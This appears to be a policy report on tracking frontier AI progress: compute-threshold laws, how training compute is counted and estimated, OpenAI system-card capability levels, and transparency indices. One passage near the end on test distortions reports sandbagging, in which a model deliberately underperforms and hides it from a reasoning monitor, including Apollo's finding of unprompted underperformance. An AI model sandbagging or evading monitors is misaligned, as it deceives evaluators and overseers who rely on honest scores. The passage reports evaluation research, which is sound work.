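The ranges in brackets are the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. Epoch AI also gave a low scenario of about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and a high scenario of about 80. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI dataset.

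So far the known count is well below both. The three models above 10^26 that CSIS counted all came out by July 2025, so the total at the end of that year was at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range and less than a third of Epoch AI's median. Researchers would have to identify nine more to reach even Kumar and Manning's low estimate for the end of 2026. In a summary from July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run.

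An earlier forecast was also too early, though only slightly. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually, but the first model known to have done so was Grok 3, in February 2025. The growth trend had held up well. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 23 months earlier, or about fivefold growth a year.

Companies may have trained fewer very large models than expected, which would explain the current shortfall, or they may not have disclosed enough for anyone to estimate the compute. There is evidence for both. Companies did hold back on larger runs in 2025, for reasons discussed below. But Epoch AI also noted that developers were publishing fewer training details, and CSIS's list has no entry for Anthropic's Mythos.

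Officials with a reliable list of operation counts could quickly distinguish between the two explanations, but no law in force routinely provides such a list.

### Which operations count

Even a complete list would be hard to interpret if developers counted training compute differently. Training used to be almost entirely pre-training, so the definition of training compute hardly mattered. Now developers also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for synthetic data, which is training material that another AI model writes.

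| Law | What the developer adds together | Synthetic data | When a company modifies someone else's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal (abandoned) | Operations in one training run, which can include fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Covered only if the new run itself passes 10^26 |
| EU AI Act | Everything done before release to improve the model | Counted | Can count as a new model above a one-third limit |
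| California SB 53 | The original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Not mentioned | Covered only if the company itself uses more than 10^26 |

The EU's position on synthetic data is in Recital 111 of the Act, which names its generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning.

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, spends 5.5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 on running an older model to write part of the training data. Under California's wording the total is probably 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold. Under the European method it is 1.05 × 10^26. The older model itself took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a total should include that too. If it did, Fernhill's figure would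 be about 4 × 10^26, more than seven times the pre-training alone.

The definition also affects growth rates, because the mix of training work is changing. According to the same article, most language models until 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that in small experimental models the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to about 28 percent as the compute budget grew. If frontier developers raised the share they use after pre-training from 1 percent to 28 percent while their total compute grew fivefold, a series based only on pre-training would grow only about 3.6-fold. The experiments used models of at most 680 million parameters, so the shares at the frontier could be quite different.

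An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains what counts as training compute (European Commission, 2025). One permitted method is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model for legal and news work, applies this method. The model's developers started from an existing open-weight model and counted only the compute for their own training, including the chips that ran "judge" models, which grade the new model's answers during reinforcement learning.

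Another developer might easily leave the judge model's compute out of its total. If 2,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. If 500 more chips run the judge model at the same rate over the same period, the total rises to 2.6 × 10^24. Leaving out the judge model would lower the reported figure by a fifth.

For modified models, Steptoe gave the Commission's rough limit as a third of the original model's training compute, while the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines use the fixed figure when the modifying company cannot know or estimate the original's training compute. So if Fernhill spends 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 6 × 10^25, it is under the limit of 2 × 10^25 and the Commission gets no new notice. If the original developer keeps its total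 secret and Fernhill cannot estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24, and Fernhill becomes responsible for a new systemic-risk model. The Commission could therefore receive more notices simply because developers had become more secretive.

### Why compute may say less about capability

Governments based their thresholds on training compute mainly because models trained with more of it tended to be better. That link has weakened among frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 (August 2025) with less compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025), although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

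By around September 2024, researchers had found ways to train models to reason through problems, mostly with reinforcement learning. With these methods, a developer could match a model's earlier performance using about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken too much time and too many experiments when competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

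The same pattern held for other companies. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, some of the best models of 2025 would have been below the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted.

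A company can also use less compute for its final training run while using more overall. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An official tracking only final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was scaling down in 2025.

The dip may be temporary. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that tying up so many for months would have been "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027, after companies had built larger data centers. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released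 GPT-6 but does not appear to have published its training compute, so outsiders cannot easily check that prediction.

Even if developers return to larger training runs, the models just above a fixed threshold will keep getting more capable because training methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates of this gain that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compounds to between about 6-fold and 150-fold over three years. A developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2026 could therefore get a model that would have needed between 6 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^28 operations in 2023.

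Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason longer or choose the best of several answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law attaches a duty to this compute. It argues that a model that makes many attempts might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers at once. That hundredfold reduction is probably too high as a general rule, since it is ten times the pre-training reduction that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training compute to compute for answering users, and recommends counting both.

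Distillation may be the harder problem for the laws. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Generating 1,000 examples takes very little compute, so Europe's rule on synthetic data would add almost nothing to the student's compute total.

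Specialized models can be dangerous at much lower levels of training compute. ESM3, a model trained on protein data, took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's upper threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as an upper-tier model. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and ESM3 used about ten times that amount.

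### What compute is still good for

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, a use that does not require compute to measure capability precisely. Compute is easy to quantify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A regulator that waited for test results would have no warning of a large run while it was in progress.

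*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that companies do not always track the exact compute they use. But a company that has reserved 50,000 chips for three months can estimate its compute well enough to tell whether it is near a threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the EU AI Act's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" because the rest of the Act regulates AI according to its use. *Beyond Training* calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

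Heim and Koessler's defense of compute thresholds as a filter works well for deciding which companies to contact. A filter can flag some harmless models and miss a few risky ones, because officials can correct it with other evidence, as the Commission can with ESM3. But to measure trends, researchers would need more than the filter provides. They would need test results as well as compute to track how fast capabilities are growing, and the actual compute totals to track how fast compute is growing.

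### Who can move the line

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold but provides no formula for updating it automatically, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research center, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that they also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. By April 2026 European governments had asked for an update too, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

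None of the American training thresholds has changed either. The Commerce Department could have updated the federal threshold, but BIS proposed to keep it at 10^26, and then the 2023 order ended. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

Instead of occasionally moving a fixed threshold, regulators could define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest run. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, while the number above 10^25 FLOP would grow rapidly. The steadier number under the relative rule would help regulators plan their staffing.

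But a relative threshold would require officials to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders can only estimate. A company planning a model could not be sure whether the model would still be covered by the time training finished. Counting the models above the threshold would also not measure growth, because a relative threshold is designed to keep that count steady. Epoch AI's database avoids this problem by having both a relative category, "frontier" models, which were among the five largest when they came out, and a fixed one, "large-scale" models, which used more than 10^23 operations.

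The Commission could do something similar if it raised its threshold. At 10^26, most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list would leave the upper tier, and notices would probably drop sharply even while training compute was still growing. To continue the old series, the AI Office could ask developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 to report only the total operations used, and relieve them of the heavier duties.

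## Can published safety reports be turned into a trend series?

Operation counts measure how fast training runs are growing. Tracking what the models can do also requires test results, many of which frontier developers already publish in their system cards. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one, so the cards are the closest thing to mandatory public data on capabilities.

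A researcher could try to build a trend series from published safety reports by making a table with a row for each model release. It would have columns for the date, the scores on dangerous-capability tests, the danger level the company assigned, the outside testers and the training compute. OpenAI is a good company to start with because the level it assigns to its models' hacking ability rose twice between September 2025 and September 2026.

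### What two system cards contain

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). The table lists information from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

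| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Card published | February 5, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity level | High, as a precaution | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry level | High | High, as a precaution |
| Self-improvement level | Below High | Below High |
| OpenAI's main cyber tests | Capture the Flag, CVE-Bench, Cyber Range | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench, attacks supervised by experts |
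| Outside testers | Irregular, Apollo Research | Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute |
| Training compute | None given | None given |

Only the last row is empty, because OpenAI's section on Astra's data and training describes how the company filters data and teaches models to reason but gives no operation count, number of chips or training dates. A researcher plotting test scores against compute would need an independent estimate of the compute.

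The cards can also change after publication. By September 29, OpenAI had updated the Astra card on three dates. It corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly, and added results from new versions of its tests of whether Astra does what OpenAI intends. Anyone building a series would have to save dated copies.

### Hacking ability, from below High to Critical

OpenAI has published a cyber level for each of its recent coding models. It rated three of them below High in the *GPT-5-Codex System Card*, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, all published before SB 53 took effect.

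| Date | Model | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but expected later models to cross soon |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Could not rule out Critical |
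| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

A High model removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

In February, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. It applied the level because the model was the first to pass all of its "canary thresholds", minimum scores on three tests:

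- On Capture the Flag, a set of hacking puzzles, it matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, it scored 90 percent against 87 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.
- On the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight.

The largest gain was therefore on the Cyber Range, to which OpenAI had just added four scenarios. Counting the older and newer scenarios separately gives a different result.

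| Model | Solved, of 11 older scenarios | Solved, of 4 new scenarios | Published pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | No result | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex solved only one more of the older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had placed below High three months earlier. The published rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking appears to count the four scenarios without a result as failures. Excluding those scenarios would make the rate 64 percent. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so a model that succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

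The card is also inconsistent about which model solved a scenario called Leaked Token. It is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the text but GPT-5.2-Codex in the results table, and only the table fits the published pass rates. OpenAI fixed an unintended weakness in the scenario after releasing GPT-5.2-Codex, so that pass may have come from the weakness. A researcher copying the numbers into a spreadsheet could easily miss these problems.

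GPT-5.3-Codex improved more than the count shows. In one new scenario, it had to notice that a server was running altered software, find a copy of that software, figure out how it worked and break into the server. Earlier models managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, called the High level "a conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation*. According to the system card, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of Irregular's three categories of hacking challenge. On simulated network attacks, for example, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86 percent. Irregular used different software to run at least some of the older models, so the gaps may not be exact. But OpenAI probably moved to High in February as much out of caution as because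 of a jump in ability.

### The move to Critical

The evidence of growth after February is much stronger. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol later solved six of ten and Astra nine of ten. These results are the closest the cards come to a trend series, because one outside company ran a test of the same name on all three models. The cards do not establish that Irregular used the same challenges in February and September, so a careful researcher would ask the company before treating the scores as a trend.

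The official levels don't show most of that growth. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High, although the first solved no challenges and the second solved six. If OpenAI keeps Critical as its top level, Astra's successors could improve greatly without changing the series.

A single level also covers abilities that improve at different rates. Between February and September, the average success rate of OpenAI's models on Irregular's shorter challenges rose from 72 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws and from 86 to 100 percent in network attacks. In avoiding detection, it barely changed, going from 53 to 52 percent. Irregular used only part of its collection of challenges in February, so the comparison is imperfect.

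For the Critical decision, OpenAI relied partly on long attacks against real software. It gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, and its experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results can be right, because the testers chose different targets and may have pushed the model to different degrees.

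The August entry in the series shows how much a reported level depends on the evidence available at the time. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and about four weeks later said that Astra had. Astra may have been trained somewhat further in between, but the change could simply mean that OpenAI had finished more tests.

OpenAI's biology and chemistry level has stayed at High from GPT-5-Codex to Astra. Some of the underlying scores have also barely changed. On a test of predicting whether altered viruses will package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529. Astra got the highest score yet recorded by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, on one virology test, but it scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test, 61.6 against 67.6 percent. An unchanged level could therefore mean that progress is slow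 or that the level covers a wide range of capability.

### Why scores from different cards don't line up

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with new ones, because its tests, graders and policies change. Its stated reasons for these changes are mostly good.

None of the three cyber tests from February is among Astra's main tests. OpenAI retired Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them for the scores to show further progress. Some of the replacements already have the same problem. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.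 OpenAI responded by building a version with only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

Price statisticians have a similar problem when a product disappears from the shops. They record the prices of the old product and its replacement in the same month and use the overlap to join the two series. OpenAI provides some overlap by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests and reporting two retired biology tests one last time. But extending the cyber series back to February would require one model's scores on both sets of cyber tests, and neither card appears to include them.

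Even an overlap would not give the scores a common unit. Suppose model B solves twice as many easy puzzles as model A, and model C solves four times as many hard puzzles as model B. Multiplying the gains would make C eight times as good as A, but that number has no clear meaning because easy and hard puzzles require different amounts of skill. METR tries to supply a common unit by converting tasks into the time skilled people need to do them.

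Safety training also distorts the scores, because developers teach models to refuse dangerous questions and a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Astra answered 55.78 percent of OpenAI's virology questions correctly. OpenAI also publishes a score of 63.11 percent, which counts refusals as correct. Excluding refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 60 percent.

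On another biology test, whether Astra reached OpenAI's 80 percent threshold depended on how refusals were counted. It scored 63.33 percent with refusals counted as failures and 90 percent with refusals counted as successes. A trend line based on the lower scores might suggest a decline in knowledge from earlier models when Astra had only refused more often.

Small changes to a test or its human baseline are easier to miss. OpenAI described 22.1 percent as the median expert's score on the virology test in its February report, and as the experts' average in its September report. The test had 350 questions in February and 322 in September. On a test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI described 54 percent as the experts' "consensus" score in one report and as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the other. These changes don't make the results false, but each could shift a trend line.

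Models might also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this in secret. Astra was following instructions, but Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions even when it hadn't been given a goal that would explain this. If models do this more often as they improve, published scores will understate progress by a growing amount.

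An industry-wide series would also have to combine different companies' scales. Even within OpenAI, "High" means helping novices create known biological threats in one area and matching a capable mid-career research engineer in another. Companies also change their categories, as Google did when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, in line with the EU's Code of Practice. A count of models across the industry that had reached their developer's top level would therefore combine levels that mean different things.

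Finally, companies publish system cards when they release models. OpenAI was already using Astra internally before September, but someone reading only system cards would have dated its hacking ability to its release. OpenAI's public warning in August was voluntary. If a company built a stronger model and never released it, the model would be missing from the series.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found

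Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to score disclosure across the industry every year since 2023. In the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, judged 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The work took about a year:

1. Each company's flagship model as of May 2025 became the subject of its score.
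2. Seven companies wrote reports answering the questions. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents.
3. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent and settled the rest by discussion.
4. The companies could dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The table gives the share of points that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI earned in four areas.

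| Company and model | Compute | Data properties | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 26% | 15% | 40% | 32% |

There were nine compute questions, so 11 percent is one point. Google and xAI each earned that point by saying they used their own machines. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute in their final training runs. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its at $7 million to $8 million, so both projects were fairly small. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI's estimates suggest used the most compute, which are also the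 ones a government would most want to measure.

Test results were easier to find but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company said how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not rule out the kind of memorization that OpenAI later suspected in Astra. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Google, Meta and xAI did not name the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

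The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues read the drop as a reversal of earlier progress, but they had also changed the questions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. The 2024 edition covered 14 companies, but only seven companies wrote reports in 2025, and newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14, pulled the average down. The 2024 rise had a similar problem, because that year the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public.

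Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged questions would give a fairer trend, though nine questions are too few to show much about compute, data and testing at once. If the next edition keeps the 2025 questions, comparing those two editions will give a better trend.

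Wan and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could collect the information. For the six companies that had not written reports, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed information they had found on eight. It did worse on data and compute, where the answers are usually deep in a few long documents. An agent could therefore help to gather system cards cheaply, but people would still need to check the numbers, and figures that companies left out would still be missing.

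### Did SB 53 add information?

The law seems mainly to have made OpenAI's existing practice compulsory. OpenAI was already publishing its decisions on biology and cyber levels in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect. The February 2026 card contains the same kinds of decision and still has no compute figures.

The Astra card is very detailed, but it is hard to attribute the detail to SB 53 because there were other possible reasons for it. Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model, the company had to explain its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's AI Office had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier.

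SB 53 could matter more for companies that published less. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned it about its earlier promises, according to Stanford Report (2025). Since January, a large developer that did either with a frontier model would be breaking California law. But neither Epoch AI nor CSIS lists Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 among the models above 10^26 operations, so if those lists are right, the law would not have covered either case.

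The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Readers have slightly more reason to trust a score when the company could face a penalty for inventing it, but an accurate score can still come from an easy test.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) repeats other critics' complaint that the law supplies only "disclosure of intentions". The system cards do report results, but OpenAI publishes far more results than the law requires. Since the law asks only for summaries, OpenAI could probably replace its 15 Cyber Range results with a short summary and still comply. Researchers could then no longer separate the old scenarios from the new ones.

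## How do developers' own figures compare with independent estimates?

System cards contain many test scores but rarely the number of operations used in training. Most public knowledge of the size of frontier training runs therefore comes from outside researchers, above all Epoch AI, who estimate it from indirect evidence. Exact reports from developers would help most where those estimates are poor or where outsiders have no evidence to base an estimate on.

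### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer does not publish how much computation it used to train a model, Epoch AI's researchers estimate it from the hardware, if they know what was used. According to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, they multiply the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilization (the share of that peak in use). The European Commission's guidelines also allow this method. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI reported training its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilization, and estimated that the training took 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

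Independent estimators can count the operations used in training directly if they know the model's size and how much data it learned from. For a language model, this total, called training compute, is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how fully the chips were used.

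When developers disclose neither, researchers can estimate a closed model's compute from its test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then use the curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score. They combine the estimates from many tests with any evidence about the developer's computers.

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, releases a closed model and some details leak.

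| Method | What outsiders know | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 40,000 H100s ran for 90 days | 9 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | Utilization could be 30 or 50 percent |
| Size and data | 10^12 parameters, 2 × 10^13 tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | The model may use only some of its parameters for each token |
| Test scores | Fernhill's model scores 80 percent on a test where known models score 50 percent at 10^25 operations and 70 percent at 10^26 | About 3 × 10^26 | Better training methods raise scores without more compute |

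The first estimate runs from just below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations to well above it, so knowing exactly how many chips Fernhill used, and for how long, would not be enough to tell whether the laws covered the model. The second estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 if the model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, as some designs do, so it is less precise than it looks.

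Estimates of training compute can also be wrong when developers leave out technical details. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model trained on a single chip for a week. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized cores, and those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI grades each entry in its database by how far off it could be. Each grade stands for a 90 percent range, so the true value should fall outside that range about one time in ten.

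| Grade | Possible error either way | Range around an estimate of 10^26 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | The developer reports everything except utilization |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 | The number format is also unclear |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 | Researchers have to guess the chips and training time |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 its lowest confidence grade because it relied on secondhand reports about the model's training. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 operations, so the estimate cannot establish whether the model passed the European threshold of 10^25. For most models, the compute figure may be somewhat more certain than the grade suggests, because the grade reflects whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and the amount of training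 data.

A developer's exact figure could also differ from Epoch AI's even if both are correct, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main compute figure, while California includes it. A model just above the state threshold by California's count could therefore appear below it in Epoch AI's database.

Outsiders have very little information for estimating the compute used to train the closed models of 2026, because system cards such as OpenAI's omit chip counts and training times. They have to rely on test scores, which reinforcement learning has made a worse guide to compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing models trained with similarly efficient methods, but for a new method there may be no such models with known compute.

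Compute estimates based on test scores are also useless for studying whether compute still predicts capability, since they are calculated by assuming that it does. Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of such studies.

### What exact figures would add

Individual estimates can be poor and still produce a good trend, because some are too high and others too low. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 powers of ten) and each estimate is typically off by a factor of about three (0.5 powers of ten), which is between Epoch AI's two better grades.

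An official fits a straight line through the estimates to find the growth rate. The error in the line's slope depends on how many models there are and how far apart they came out:

1. Take six models released at equal intervals over one year. They came out 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 years before the middle of the year, and the same distances after it.
2. Square those six distances and add them up, which gives 0.70.
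3. Divide the error of 0.5 by the square root of 0.70. The growth rate is typically off by about 0.60.
4. For 30 models spread evenly over five years, the squares add up to about 67, and the same division gives about 0.06.

With estimates for 30 models, an official can be fairly sure that compute is growing between 3.8-fold and 6.6-fold a year. With six models from one year, the range at a similar level of confidence runs from a two-thirds fall to an 80-fold increase. Exact reports from developers would add little to the estimate based on 30 models, but would help a great deal in finding out whether growth has just changed.

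Companies build models of different sizes on purpose. A developer may release a small model in March and a very large one in April, and that difference would remain in the data even if both reports were exact. Suppose models typically differ from the trend by 0.4 powers of ten for such reasons.

| Evidence | Error in yearly growth, 30 models over five years | Error in yearly growth, six models over one year |
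|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates, if models differ only by the trend | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Outside estimates, with real differences | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Exact reports, with real differences | 0.05 | 0.48 |

If growth sped up from fivefold to 25-fold a year, the rate would rise by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. That is less than the typical error with outside estimates and about one and a half times the typical error with exact reports. After one year, an official with exact figures would have good reason to suspect a change but could not be sure.

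Mandatory reports could reduce the error further by covering models that outsiders know nothing about. With exact figures for 20 models in the year instead of six, the error would fall from 0.48 to about 0.30. If the official only wants to know how much compute went into large training runs that year, complete reports would give the total without a trend line.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which makes the outside estimates look more accurate than they are. If researchers overestimated compute by an extra 26 percent each year, perhaps because better training methods raised test scores, they would measure growth of 0.80 instead of 0.70, no matter how many models they included. Exact figures for even a few models a year would reveal this kind of growing error.

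Some evidence suggests that the long-term trend is sound. Epoch AI based one analysis on 63 frontier models published from 2018 onward, assuming the most likely number format where the developer had not given one. It also separately estimated the trends in three factors behind the growth, and the product of those trends agreed with its direct estimate. But only 22 models had utilization estimates, so a gradual change in utilization would be hard to detect.

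### What only developers know

Better estimates would not cover everything, because some facts leave almost no public trace. Planned runs are one, as the Commerce proposal recognized. The others mostly concern what happens inside the company:

- **Unreleased models.** According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by early November. Outside researchers could not have included them in any trend.
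- **Internal use.** About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. A count of customers or revenue would not reveal this work.
- **The division of compute.** Outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power a company has, but have difficulty dividing it between research and serving customers.

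Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research done mainly by AI, the share was about 12 percent. These shares can't be used to estimate growth in compute because the total is unknown.

Developers' own figures are also easy to misread. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described Anthropic's as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", which would include the machines that serve customers. A standard form with defined totals would prevent this confusion.

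### When METR's tests ran out of hard tasks

Outside researchers can check capabilities more easily than compute, because they can test a model without knowing how the company built it. METR's time horizon is the best-known independent measure. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes half of the time.

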